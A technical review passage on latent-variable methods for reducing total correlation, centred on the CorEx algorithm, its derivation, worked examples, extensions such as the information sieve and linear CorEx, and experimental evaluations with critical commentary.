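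Smaller latents remove little of the dependence in the triple. Setting Λ = X3 removes none, because the other two coins still determine each other. A two-valued latent that indicates only whether the outcome is 000 removes 0.12 bits.

### Limits on the size of the latent

The simplest limit is on the number of values Λ can take, which Ver Steeg and Galstyan fix at k. For a pair of observables, *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models* (2021) relates the smallest k that can remove all dependence between them to the nonnegative rank of their probability table. This rank is the smallest number of tables that add up to the probability table, where each is a column of nonnegative weights times a row of nonnegative weights. Each of these tables corresponds to one value of Λ. For the two coins the rank is 2, so a limit of two values excludes the full copy but not the copy of X1.

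The limit is more useful when the observables have many values. Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery*, consider a latent with k values that influences both X1 and X2, where X1 also influences X2 directly. If k is smaller than the number of values of either observable and the probabilities are random, then with probability 1 no k-valued latent makes X1 and X2 independent. Such a latent could only produce a joint probability table of rank k or less, and the random table has full rank. So a small latent that does make them independent suggests that X1 has no direct influence on X2. The test doesn't help with two coins, because the only latent with fewer than two values is a constant.

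A limit on entropy allows many values as long as most of them are rare. Kocaoglu and colleagues minimize

I(X1;X2|Λ) + β H(Λ)

where a larger β puts more weight on simplicity. On the two coins, the constant scores 0.531 and the copy of X1 scores β, so the constant beats the copy when β is above 0.531. Their algorithm, LatentSearch, starts from a random P(Λ|X) and repeatedly replaces it with

P(Λ|X1,X2) ∝ P(Λ|X1) × P(Λ|X2) / P(Λ)^(1−β)

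computing the terms on the right from the current version. A point where the algorithm stops changing is a stationary point of the loss, though not necessarily its global minimum.

They tested the method on simulated pairs of 20-valued observables, 500 with a direct influence between them and 500 without. For each pair they ran LatentSearch from 40 random starts and kept the lowest-entropy latent with a mediation error of at most 0.001. When the true latent also had 20 values, they could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly as long as its entropy was below about 3.5 bits, out of a possible 4.3. In this experiment they assumed that the researcher knows an upper bound on the true latent's entropy.

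In a real data set on 45,222 people, they had no such bound. They treated two attributes, such as education and occupation, as directly linked unless a latent with entropy below 80% of the smaller attribute entropy removed the dependence. The resulting network matched that of a standard algorithm except for one link. When they raised the threshold to 100%, every link disappeared, because a copy of the lower-entropy attribute always removes the dependence between two attributes and has exactly 100% of the smaller entropy.

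One can also limit I(X;Λ), the information that the latent carries about the data. Unlike entropy, it does not count noise in the latent, so appending an unrelated coin toss to Λ costs nothing. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, give the order of the three measures: information is at most entropy, which is at most the logarithm of the number of values. Four latents with zero mediation error on the two coins show how the choice of measure matters:

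| | Values | H(Λ), bits | I(X;Λ), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 4 | 1.469 | 1.469 |
| Copy of X1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Both heads" with noise | 2 | 0.991 | 0.948 |
| Hidden fair coin that both coins copy with 5.3% error | 2 | 1 | 0.873 |

The last three latents have the same number of values, so limiting that number does not distinguish them. Limiting entropy favours "both heads" with noise, while limiting I(X;Λ) favours the hidden coin. The smallest possible value of I(X;Λ) at zero mediation error is called Wyner's common information.

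Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing either the least entropy or the least information at zero mediation error is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Their proof for the least information uses tables whose nonzero entries are all equal, with the same number d of them in each row. For these tables, a copy of the row variable is the best latent unless some set of rows and some set of columns form a rectangle of more than d entries, all nonzero. Deciding whether such a rectangle exists is NP-hard, so it is also hard to decide whether any latent beats the copy.

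### Limits on the form of the latent

A parametric family, such as the one-factor model, restricts how each observable depends on Λ. Whether this rules out a trivial latent can depend on the number of observables. If two items have a correlation of 0.56, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 fit, but so do loadings of 1 and 0.56, which make the trait a copy of the first item. Adding the third item from the earlier example rules out this copy, because only the loadings 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 then fit (up to reversing all the signs). A latent class model with one class for every answer pattern is too large a family to rule out trivial latents, because it includes the full copy.

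Suppes and colleagues describe a restriction that works even for two observables. It applies when the two mixed outcomes are equally probable, as they are for the two coins, and it requires X1 and X2 to have the same average at every value of Λ. A copy of X1 fails because, when it shows heads, X1 is certain to be heads but X2 is heads only 90% of the time. The full copy fails on the mixed outcomes, while the hidden fair coin passes. Under this restriction, the covariance of X1 and X2 equals the variance of their shared average across the values of Λ. The covariance therefore cannot be negative, so two coins that usually disagree have no such latent.

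Ver Steeg and Galstyan search for several latents at once and assign each observable to only one of them. With this restriction, a solution with a separate latent for every observable cannot score well, because a group of one has no total correlation to explain. They chose the restriction because it makes the objective a lower bound on TC(X). The latent for a group of two can still be a copy of one member, and the restriction does not limit how much information a latent carries about a larger group.

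Requiring low redundancy error as well as low mediation error limits what the latent contains rather than its size. A latent can be any size if each observable alone determines it. For n exact copies of a long message, the message itself has zero redundancy and mediation error, but a tight entropy limit would exclude it. The requirement does penalize a latent that copies all the observables whenever they have private detail. It may also leave no good latent. In the XOR triple, a latent with zero mediation error must determine all three coins, and any single coin leaves at least 1 bit of uncertainty about that latent.

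## Correlation explanation (CorEx): objective, algorithm and first experiments

Correlation explanation (CorEx) limits the latent only by its number of values, k. Ver Steeg and Galstyan look for the probabilistic function of the observables that lowers total correlation the most:

maximize TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) over all P(Λ|X), where Λ has k values

TC(X) depends only on the data, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the residual dependence TC(X|Λ). By the identity given earlier, it is also the same as maximizing Σ I(Xi;Λ) − I(X;Λ). The objective cannot exceed TC(X), and it reaches TC(X) only if a Λ with k values can make the observables conditionally independent.

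For a survey with fifty questions and five possible answers to each, the best latent has a form that needs only 251 numbers when k = 2. A direct search over P(Λ|X) looks hopeless because it needs at least one number for each of the 5⁵⁰ (about 10³⁵) possible answer sheets.

### The equation for the best latent

Suppose one raises P(λ|x), the probability that Λ takes the value λ when the data are x. Differentiating the mutual information shows that I(X;Λ) changes at the rate P(x) log[P(λ|x)/P(λ)] and that I(Xi;Λ) changes at the rate P(x) log[P(λ|xi)/P(λ)]. At an optimum, moving a little probability from one value of Λ to another cannot improve the objective. The difference between the summed rates for the single observables and the rate for all of them jointly must therefore be the same for every λ. Solving for P(λ|x) gives

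**P(λ|x) = P(λ) × Π [P(λ|xi) / P(λ)] / Z(x)**

where the product runs over the observables and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each observable multiplies the probability of λ by the factor that its value alone would justify, and an observable that carries no information about Λ contributes a factor of 1.

The right-hand side contains only the marginals P(λ) and P(λ|xi). For the survey and k = 2, that is one number for P(λ) and five for each question. The marginals depend on P(λ|x), so the equation does not give P(λ|x) directly. Ver Steeg and Galstyan solve it by iteration. They start from some P(λ|x), compute its marginals, insert them on the right to get a new P(λ|x), and repeat.

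The iteration also avoids enumerating the 10³⁵ answer sheets, because it computes P(λ|x) only for the samples in the data. To estimate P(λ|xi), it averages P(λ|x) over the samples that share the value xi. The accuracy of this average depends on the number of samples, not the number of observables. With very few samples, though, chance patterns still look like dependence. Ver Steeg (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, mentions a later version that smooths the estimated marginals for this reason.

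With a single latent, CorEx is the same procedure as EM for a latent class model with k classes, an existing statistical method. The E-step for that model computes P(λ|x) in proportion to P(λ) × Π P(xi|λ). Bayes' rule turns each P(xi|λ) into P(λ|xi) P(xi) / P(λ), and since P(xi) is the same for every λ, the result agrees with CorEx's formula for P(λ|x). Re-estimating the marginals is the M-step. However, the derivation of CorEx does not assume that a latent class model generated the data.

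Later in 2014, Ver Steeg and Galstyan proved in *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* that these updates never lower the objective and converge to a stationary point. The proof treats P(λ), P(xi|λ) and P(λ|x) as three separate arguments of the objective. Each update maximizes the objective over one argument while the other two stay fixed, and the objective cannot exceed TC(X). They also showed that at a stationary point the average over the data of log Z(x), where Z(x) is the normalizing constant, equals the objective, so this average measures how much dependence the latent accounts for.

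### The iteration on two coins

For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, the algorithm can start with k = 2 and a latent that disagrees with each coin 20% of the time. One such latent matches the coins with probability 5/6 when they agree and takes either value with equal probability when they differ.

Suppose both coins show heads. The weight for Λ = heads is 0.5 × (0.8/0.5)² = 1.28, and the weight for tails is 0.5 × (0.2/0.5)² = 0.08, so the new probability of heads is 1.28/1.36, or 94.1%. When the coins differ, their factors cancel and Λ remains a fair toss. The new latent therefore disagrees with each coin with probability 0.9 × 0.059 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.103. Further updates give:

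| | Disagreement with each coin | Drop in total correlation, bits | Residual dependence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.290 |
| After 1 update | 0.103 | 0.434 | 0.097 |
| After 2 updates | 0.062 | 0.522 | 0.009 |
| After 3 updates | 0.054 | 0.531 | 0.0002 |
| Limit | 0.0528 | 0.531 | 0 |

The limit is the hidden fair coin from earlier sections. Two coins that each copy a hidden coin with error rate e differ from each other with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 0.1 when e = 0.0528. At the limit, Z(x) is 1.8 when the coins agree and 0.2 when they differ, so the average of log₂ Z(x) is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits. Ver Steeg and Pereyra's published CorEx program also reports log Z(x) for each sample to indicate how surprising the sample is. When the two coins differ, log Z(x) is −2.32 bits.

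A copy of X1 is also a fixed point. If Λ = X1, then P(λ|x1) is zero whenever λ differs from x1, which makes the whole product zero, so the update returns the same latent. The copy also lowers total correlation by 0.531 bits, so the objective does not favor the hidden coin over it.

Many other latents tie with these two. A fair coin Λ that X1 and X2 copy with error rates e1 and e2 is a fixed point with the same objective value whenever e1 + e2 − 2 e1 e2 = 0.1. The starting point determines which of these latents the iteration reaches. For example, if the initial latent disagrees with X1 15% of the time and with X2 25% of the time, the iteration settles at disagreement rates of 4.5% and 6.0%.

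Adding a third coin breaks the tie between the hidden coin and a copy of X1. Suppose three coins each copy the hidden coin with a 5.28% error rate, so any two agree 90% of the time. Their total correlation is 1.152 bits. Conditioning on the hidden coin removes all of it, while conditioning on a copy of X1 removes 1.062 bits and leaves the other two coins slightly dependent.

The copy of X1 is still a fixed point, so the updates can stop short of the best value, but it is now unstable. If Λ differs from X1 in a small fraction of cases, each update multiplies that fraction by about 4.2, compared with exactly 1 for two coins. A search from a random start is therefore unlikely to end at the copy.

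The starting latent must also carry some information about the data. If Λ is pure noise, every factor in the product is 1 and the updates leave Λ unchanged.

In the XOR triple, where each pair of coins is independent, the marginals provide much less information. The total correlation is 1 bit. Starting from the two-valued latent that marks the outcome 000, which removes 0.12 bits, the updates stop at 0.17 bits.

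### Several latents

Most data have more than one source of dependence. A single latent could record m two-valued factors at once, but it would need 2ᵐ values. Ver Steeg and Galstyan instead use m latents with k values each, and give each latent Λj its own group of observables Gj:

maximize Σj [ TC(X in Gj) − TC(X in Gj | Λj) ], where no observable is in two groups

Let αij be 1 if observable i belongs to group j and 0 otherwise. The objective is then

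Σj [ Σi αij I(Xi;Λj) − I(X;Λj) ]

and the equation for each latent is the earlier one with αij as an exponent:

P(λj|x) = P(λj) × Πi [P(λj|xi) / P(λj)]^αij / Zj(x)

An observable outside the group has exponent 0 and contributes a factor of 1.

Adding latents does not always improve this objective. For four copies of one fair bit, one latent covering all four accounts for 3 bits, two latents covering two copies each account for 2 bits in total, and four latents covering one copy each account for none. If the user sets m too high, some latents should therefore end up with no observables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan described this as choosing the optimal number of latents automatically.

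In the public reviews for the machine learning conference NIPS, one reviewer objected that such a claim needs a proof, and compared it to finding the correct number of clusters, which is provably impossible in some frameworks. The authors replied that they meant optimal for their own objective. Another reviewer pointed out that the authors claimed to need no assumptions but assumed discrete variables and one latent per observable. They answered that they make no assumptions about the process that generated the data.

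The reply holds for the objective, but the solution has a definite form. When each observable can belong to only one group, CorEx sorts the observables into groups and fits a latent class model to each group. A real observable that depends on two factors is then assigned to only one of them.

### The algorithm

1. The user chooses m and k. The program draws every weight αij at random between ½ and 1, and assigns random probabilities P(λj|x) to every sample.
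2. It estimates P(λj) and P(λj|xi) by averaging over the samples.
3. From these marginals it computes the mutual information I(Xi;Λj) for every observable and every latent.
4. It moves the weights αij part of the way towards an assignment of each observable to one latent.
5. It recomputes P(λj|x) for every sample from the equation above.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the estimated objective has almost stopped changing, or for 1,000 rounds at most.

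For given marginals, the best assignment gives each observable to the latent with which it has the most mutual information. Making that assignment at once would produce abrupt jumps, because early in the search the latents are still close to random. Ver Steeg and Galstyan therefore use a soft assignment:

new αij = 0.7 × old αij + 0.3 × exp( γ [ I(Xi;Λj) − the largest I(Xi;Λ) over all latents ] )

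The exponential is 1 for the latent with the most information about Xi and smaller for the others, with γ determining how much smaller. γ is set to (1 + Dj)/H(Xi), where Dj is 500 times the dependence that Λj accounts for so far, in nats (1 nat is 1.443 bits).

Suppose the best latent captures 50% of an observable's entropy and a rival captures 30%. When the rival accounts for no dependence, its exponential is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, so the observable still contributes to both latents. Once the rival accounts for 0.1 nats, the exponential falls to exp(−51 × 0.2) ≈ 0.00004, and the weight shrinks by 30% per round.

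Ver Steeg and Pereyra give an example with four samples of five yes/no variables, in which the first three variables are identical and so are the last two. With m = 2, the program finds the two groups and reports 1.385 and 0.692 nats, or 2 bits and 1 bit to within rounding.

Each round takes a number of steps proportional to m × n × N, where m is the number of latents, n the number of observables and N the number of samples. For fixed m, the running time of a round grows linearly with n. Methods that compare every pair of observables need about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 observables, and many methods for learning latent trees are even slower.

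The 2014 paper says that the updates never lower the objective and converge to a local optimum. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* restricts this guarantee to fixed weights. Changing the weights can lower the objective, so that paper's procedure stops after ten rounds without improvement.

Like EM, CorEx can converge to a local optimum that is not the global one, so users run it from several random starts and keep the result that explains the most total correlation. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016), which adapts the method to topics in text, also recommends this and suggests adding topics until each new one adds little to the objective.

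### Synthetic trees

In the first experiment, Ver Steeg and Galstyan generated data from a known tree and checked whether CorEx could recover it. A hidden root has eight hidden branches, and each branch is a binary variable that differs from the root with probability 1/3. Each branch has c observable leaves. A leaf takes the value of its branch with probability 2/c and is otherwise "erased", which counts as a third value. For the 8c leaves in total, they drew 16c samples or 200, whichever was larger.

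The task was to sort the leaves into their eight groups. Ver Steeg and Galstyan scored the result with the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of leaves that two groupings both put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance, so that a random grouping scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

The experiments compared CorEx with standard methods, including k-means, principal and independent component analysis, hierarchical and spectral clustering, and restricted Boltzmann machines (a type of neural network). Most ran with the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn, and a few were tried with several settings. For methods that need numerical input, leaf values were coded as 0 or 1, and erased leaves as 0.5. Most methods recovered the groups fairly well when there were few leaves, but only CorEx continued to do so as the number of leaves grew. Independent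 component analysis and hierarchical clustering were the next best.

The design explains much of this gap. With 16c samples, two leaves of the same branch both show its value in about 64/c samples, which is four samples for c = 16 and less than one for c = 128. A method that compares leaves in pairs therefore has almost no evidence in a large tree. But each leaf shows its branch's value in about 32 samples, however large c is. Once a latent roughly tracks the branch, comparing a leaf with the latent is much more informative than comparing two leaves.

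The experiment is a good test of whether a method can pool many weak signals, but it also favours CorEx, because the data come from a tree in which each leaf has one parent. One NIPS reviewer doubted that the k-means comparison was fair, because k-means groups variables by Euclidean distance, while the aim is to group them by statistical dependence.

The paper also reports that CorEx perfectly recovered the values of the hidden branches, but under the stated design this cannot hold for every sample. All the leaves of a branch are erased with probability (1 − 2/c)ᶜ, or about 13% for large c, leaving no direct information about the branch's value.

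The experiments did not compare CorEx with other algorithms for learning latent trees. Ver Steeg and Galstyan argued that these scale too poorly, citing a survey in which only one of 15 algorithms could process 100 samples of 10,000 variables. When a reviewer asked for an analysis of convergence, they replied that the true branches attain the global optimum on tree data, so CorEx's perfect groupings show that it reached that optimum. This evidence comes from one family of trees and doesn't rule out poor local optima in other data.

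A smaller demonstration had five true groups, some unrelated variables and ten latents. The overall grouping appeared after ten rounds and was exact after fifty. The remaining latents and the unrelated variables were easy to identify because they shared almost no information with anything.

### The personality survey

About 10,000 people taking a personality test rated their agreement with fifty statements, such as "I am the life of the party", from 1 to 5. The test's designers had written each statement to measure one of five traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness. CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that matched these traits exactly. None of the other methods recovered the traits exactly, even though each was set to look for five groups. Independent component analysis came closest. Ver Steeg and Galstyan attribute its errors to its assumption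 that the underlying factors are independent, since traits such as extraversion and agreeableness are correlated.

The questionnaire result is stronger evidence than the synthetic trees, because real answers need not satisfy the method's assumptions. However, the designers built the five groups into the questionnaire, so the result shows that CorEx can find an existing structure, not that human personality has five dimensions.

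The match also concerns only which statements belong together, not whether they are locally independent within each group. Two-valued latents are poorly suited to producing local independence. If extraversion varies continuously, people on the same side of a two-way split still differ in extraversion, so their answers to the extraversion items remain correlated. A perfect grouping can therefore leave considerable residual dependence.

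### Genomes and newsgroup posts

The genetic data came from 952 people of diverse ancestry and covered 4,170 markers, positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Some values were missing, which CorEx can handle by leaving the corresponding factor out of the product. Ver Steeg and Galstyan compared each latent with the people's known sex and geographic origin, again using the adjusted Rand index. One latent matched origin in Oceania perfectly, and others came close to matching the Americas, sub-Saharan Africa and sex. When they ran CorEx again on the values of these latents, three of the new latents corresponded closely to broader regions.

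The researchers did not give CorEx any of these labels, so the agreement is unlikely to be an accident. But they picked the matches afterward from many latents and several labels, and they ran no other method on these data. NIPS reviewers asked for such comparisons, because without them it is unclear how hard the structure is to find. The researchers replied that they knew of no competing method that could handle their larger data sets.

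The text data consisted of 18,846 posts from twenty internet newsgroups, and the observables were the 10,000 most frequent words. For the 1,000 most common words, each observable indicated whether the word was absent, present but rarer than average, or more frequent than average. The other observables indicated only whether the word was present or absent. Ver Steeg and Galstyan first used 100 latents to sort the words into large groups and then ran CorEx within each group, which produced 326 latents. They set the numbers of latents in the higher layers by hand.

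Most of the latents were active in about 1% of posts, so the researchers mainly checked precision, the share of those posts that had a given label. One latent marked comic-book sales, and all of its posts came from the for-sale newsgroup. Another had 90% precision for the cryptography newsgroup and was active in 55% of that group's posts.

Several of the perfect matches were artefacts. One latent identified every post that contained an image encoded as text, because the encoding produced strings of unusual short tokens. Three others each identified a single author, because these authors ended their posts with long quotations that the signature-stripping program had missed.

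These latents are correct solutions to the CorEx problem. If ten rare words occur only together, in 1% of posts, each word has an entropy of 0.081 bits. A latent that marks those posts then accounts for 9 × 0.081 = 0.73 bits of total correlation, more than the two coins have. The objective rewards the most repeated information, which in raw text can be a signature as easily as a topic.

### Tests by another group

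In *Progressive EM for Latent Tree Models and Hierarchical Topic Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared CorEx with their own method, hierarchical latent tree analysis (HLTA), which builds a tree of latents by fitting and comparing many small models. *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (2016) repeated the comparison with a newer version of HLTA, training each method on 80% of the documents and measuring the log-likelihood of the rest, where values closer to zero are better. On newsgroup posts with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the average log-likelihood per document was −114 for HLTA, −149 for CorEx and −183 for a method based on latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model.

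CorEx also produced less coherent topics than HLTA, meaning the top words in its topics appeared together in fewer posts. Its coherence score on these posts varied much more across the three runs (a spread of 1.48, compared with 0.09 for HLTA), which is a reason to use many random starts.

CorEx took 779 minutes on this data set and HLTA took 66. On a set of research papers, CorEx's running time rose 22-fold, from 53 to 1,190 minutes, when the vocabulary grew from 1,000 to 10,000 words. The running time is linear in the number of words only when the number of latents is fixed. The researchers set that number to roughly match the number of HLTA topics, so it probably grew with the vocabulary. On 300,000 *New York Times* articles with 10,000 words, CorEx did not finish within 72 hours.

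The developers of HLTA ran both comparisons, using the default settings of CorEx. The likelihood test may also disadvantage CorEx, because CorEx does not produce a probability model of all the words, so they had to construct one from its latents.

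## Layers, bounds and Gaussian versions of CorEx

The latents that one run of CorEx finds often depend on each other, as extraversion and agreeableness do. A second run can use these latents as its observables, and a third can use the latents from the second. Ver Steeg and Galstyan proved in their later paper on the method that each added layer raises a lower bound on TC(X), the total correlation of the original data.

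### What each layer adds

Let Λ stand for m latents Λ1, …, Λm, each drawn separately given the data. Then H(Λ|X) is the sum of the separate entropies H(Λj|X), which gives

I(X;Λ) = Σj I(X;Λj) − TC(Λ)

where TC(Λ) is the total correlation among the latents. Substituting this into the identity for the drop in total correlation gives

**TC(X) = B(X;Λ) + TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ)**, where B(X;Λ) = Σi I(Xi;Λ) − Σj I(X;Λj)

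The last two terms cannot be negative, so B(X;Λ) is a lower bound on TC(X). It equals TC(X) exactly when the observables are independent given the latents and the latents are independent of each other.

A second layer works on the term TC(Λ), which has the same form as TC(X). In an example with four observables, X1 and X2 are copies of one fair coin, X3 and X4 are copies of another, and the two coins agree 90% of the time. The total correlation of the observables is 4 − 1.469 = 2.531 bits. If the first layer's two latents equal the two coins, its bound is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The missing 0.531 bits are the dependence between the two latents. A single latent in the second layer accounts for all of it if that latent is a hidden fair coin that each of the two coins copies independently with a 5.3% error rate. The two layers together then give the exact total correlation.

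For r layers, the bound is the sum of the B terms, one for each layer. It leaves out the residual dependence at every layer and the total correlation of the top layer, which is zero if that layer has only one latent. A user can therefore stop adding layers once a new one adds almost nothing to the bound.

For discrete variables, Ver Steeg and Galstyan also give an upper bound, which is the lower bound plus the uncertainty about each variable that remains given the layer above. Both bounds equal TC(X) exactly when every layer determines the one below it. The lower bound can be exact even when the upper bound is not. For the two coins and their hidden coin, the lower bound is exact at 0.531 bits, while the upper bound is 1.127 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two fair coins.

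Building the next layer requires a definite value of each latent for each sample, so the program uses the most probable one. Ver Steeg and Galstyan found that most learned latents are nearly deterministic, which makes this rounding harmless. With few observables, rounding leaves a little dependence. For example, if ties go to heads, rounding the hidden coin turns it into "at least one head", which leaves 0.007 bits of dependence instead of none.

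### Groups that overlap

The 2014 algorithm assigns each observable to one latent. This weakens the bound, because it replaces I(Xi;Λ) with the information in a single latent. The later paper lets an observable contribute to several latents and weights each latent by the share of its information that the others do not supply. To estimate these weights, it uses a heuristic that ranks the latents for each observable by how often that observable alone predicts their value. A latent's weight is then the share of samples in which the observable predicts it correctly but predicts every higher-ranked latent incorrectly. Ver Steeg and Galstyan say they have not determined how well this heuristic approximates the share unique to each latent.

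A synthetic test used 400 variables in four groups of 100, each variable a noisy reading of its group's hidden number. Three of the hidden numbers were independent coin tosses, and the fourth was the sum of two of them. From 100 samples, CorEx with three latents correctly linked the fourth group to both latents it depended on.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan also applied three layers, with 20, 3 and 1 latents, to the monthly returns of 388 S&P 500 companies from 1998 to 2013. Many groups matched industry sectors. The retailer Target had the largest overlap, with strong links to both a group of department stores and a group of home improvement chains. They used log Z(x) to score how surprising each month was, and the 2008 crash stood out most. The analysis treats months as independent draws, which they call a naive approximation.

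### Removing one latent at a time

A sequential method finds one latent, removes the dependence it explains, and searches what is left. Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables*, call this the information sieve. After finding Λ, it replaces each Xi with a remainder Ri that meets two conditions:

1. Given Λ, Xi and Ri determine each other.
2. Ri alone carries no information about Λ.

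The remainders together can still carry information about Λ, so the next step searches R1, …, Rn and Λ as one set. Its total correlation is Σ H(Ri) + H(Λ) − H(R,Λ). By the second condition, this equals Σ H(Ri|Λ) − H(R|Λ), and by the first, that equals TC(X|Λ), which is exactly the dependence that Λ does not explain.

For the two coins, let Λ be a copy of X1. The remainder of X1 is then a constant, and the remainder of X2 records whether the coins differ, which is independent of X1, so nothing is left to find after one step. The "both heads" latent shows why discrete data are difficult. When this latent is 1, X1 is certain, so any remainder computed from X1 and Λ is constant. When it is 0, the remainder must distinguish heads from tails. The second condition requires the remainder to have the same distribution in both cases, which is impossible here. Ver Steeg wrote in his 2017 review that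 the discrete sieve is impractical for most real problems.

The linear version avoids this difficulty. If the data are normally distributed and Λ is a weighted sum of the observables plus noise, subtracting from each Xi its best linear prediction from Λ satisfies both conditions. For standardized observables, the best weights satisfy

wi ∝ ρi / (1 − ρi²)

where ρi is the correlation between Xi and Λ. The program starts from random weights, computes the correlations, updates the weights and repeats. For the three items with loadings 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the trait itself is a solution, and the weights are in the ratio 2.22 : 1.37 : 0.94.

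In practice the program drops the noise from Λ once it has found the weights. The same weighted sum of the remainders is then zero, and continuous variables with an exact linear relation have infinite total correlation. The decomposition is therefore exact only for the noisy latent. Ver Steeg's review also warns that repeated application eventually causes numerical instability.

Ver Steeg and colleagues tested the sieve on a single hidden source observed through a growing number of variables. They kept the total capacity of the channels from source to variables constant, so each variable became noisier as they added more. With 500 samples, only the sieve still tracked the source closely when there were many variables. Factor analysis fell behind, which is odd because the Gaussian version of CorEx has the same optimum as a maximum-likelihood one-factor model, just as CorEx with one discrete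 latent is a latent class model. The gap therefore probably comes from how the programs search rather than what they optimize.

The sieve also recovered ten independent normal sources, each with its own observables. Independent component analysis cannot do this, because any rotation of independent normal variables with equal variances stays independent. When the researchers used the learned factors to classify held-out data, the sieve roughly matched factor analysis and principal component analysis on one data set. On another, with 500 variables, it was about five percent more accurate than factor analysis and about ten percent more accurate than principal component analysis.

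### Linear CorEx and its preference for one parent

Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2017), in *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality*, search for all the latents at once. They minimize

TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ), where each Λj is a weighted sum of the observables plus normal noise

These two terms make up the gap between the one-layer bound and TC(X). If both are zero, the data look as if independent factors had generated them.

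That still allows every observable to depend on every factor. To favour simpler solutions, Ver Steeg and Galstyan use the fact that independent factors usually become dependent given the value of something they both influence. If Xi has correlations r1 and r2 with two independent standardized factors, the covariance of the factors given Xi is −r1 × r2, which is zero only if r1 or r2 is zero. For normal variables, then, every observable has at most one parent exactly when the factors are independent given each observable, that is, when TC(Λ|Xi) = 0 for every i.

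They do not impose this as a constraint. Their objective includes the error in predicting Xi from the latents, and they compute the prediction with a formula that is correct only if Xi has one parent:

predicted Xi = Σj Bji Λj / (1 + Σj Rji Bji), with Bji = Rji / (1 − Rji²)

Here Rji is the correlation between Xi and Λj, and each Λj has variance 1. If Xi has one parent, the formula gives Rji Λj, the usual regression. If Xi has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two independent latents, the formula leaves an error variance of 0.330, while the best prediction leaves 0.28. The difference adds ½ log₂(0.330/0.28) = 0.12 bits to the objective. Overlapping groups are therefore allowed but penalized. The formula also avoids a matrix inversion, so the time for each step grows linearly with the number of variables.

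### When more variables mean fewer samples

Methods for recovering the structure of a graphical model usually need more samples as the number of variables grows. Ver Steeg and Galstyan argue that the opposite can hold if the number of factors stays fixed and each observable has one parent. They count the ways to divide p variables into m equal groups and use Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one possibility among many from limited information. For large p, the number of samples n must satisfy

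n ≥ 2(1 − ε) log m / log(1 + s(1 − 1/m))

where ε is the allowed error probability and s is the ratio of signal to noise in each variable. The number of variables has dropped out. For 64 factors, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, their full formula gives about 300 samples for 576 variables and about 127 for 4,096, and the limit is about 88.

The gain comes from pooling many weak signals, as in the 2014 experiment with synthetic trees. At s = 0.1, two variables with the same parent have a correlation of 0.09, which is only 1.6 standard errors above zero with 300 samples. Each variable's correlation with the parent is 0.30, or 5.2 standard errors. A weighted sum of the variables correlates more strongly with the parent as it includes more of them.

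The theorem gives only a necessary number of samples. Known guarantees that a method will succeed require more samples as p grows, so the evidence that linear CorEx benefits from extra variables is experimental. With 300 samples, 64 factors and s = 0.1, it was the only method in the 2017 tests whose groupings improved as the number of variables grew. A latent tree method was clearly better when there were few variables. Linear CorEx also fell well short of the theoretical limit, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan do not know whether the method can be improved or the bound is loose. In *Fast structure learning with modular regularization*, the 2019 version of this work, Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues report that the groupings still improve with more variables when the factors are correlated or variables have extra parents.

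### Estimating covariance matrices

The grouping, together with each variable's correlation with its parent, also gives an estimate of the whole covariance matrix. Two variables with the same parent have a covariance equal to the product of their correlations with that parent, as in the one-factor model, and variables with different parents have covariance zero.

The main baseline in these tests was the graphical lasso, which assumes that most entries of the inverse covariance matrix are zero. Each zero means that two variables are independent given all the others. A hidden factor that many variables depend on breaks this assumption, because every pair of those variables remains dependent given the rest.

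In the 2017 paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan generated data with s = 5 and compared the likelihood of new data under each estimate. For eight groups of 64 variables, linear CorEx did best at every sample size. For 32 groups of eight, a sparser matrix chosen to suit the graphical lasso, it lost narrowly with 16 samples or fewer but did best at most larger sample sizes. Both data sets satisfied the one-parent assumption exactly, which favours linear CorEx.

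Stock returns are a fairer test. The researchers used weekly returns from January 2000 to January 2017 for 1,491 US companies, which have 1,110,795 pairwise correlations. They fitted each method to a limited number of weeks and tested it on the next 26. Linear CorEx with 30 latents consistently beat the other methods. The graphical lasso matched or beat a baseline that treats all stocks as independent, while ordinary factor analysis beat that baseline only when it had enough weeks of data. The groups of stocks that linear CorEx found matched narrow industries such as home construction and bank holding companies.

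The 2019 paper reports that linear CorEx also outperformed competing methods on more than fifty real data sets, with the largest margins when there were many variables and few samples. The developers ran all of these comparisons themselves.

### Steering topics with anchor words

Text needs a different adaptation because most words are absent from most documents. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* records only whether each word appears in a document. The program computes the evidence as if every word were absent, then corrects it for the words that occur. Its running time therefore depends on the number of word occurrences rather than the number of documents times the number of words.

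This version also lets a user anchor chosen words to a topic. The weight of word i in topic j is normally at most 1, but the user fixes an anchor word's weight at a strength β of 1 or more. The CorEx update uses the weight as an exponent, so a word that makes a topic three times as probable counts as a factor of 9 when β = 2 and 243 when β = 5.

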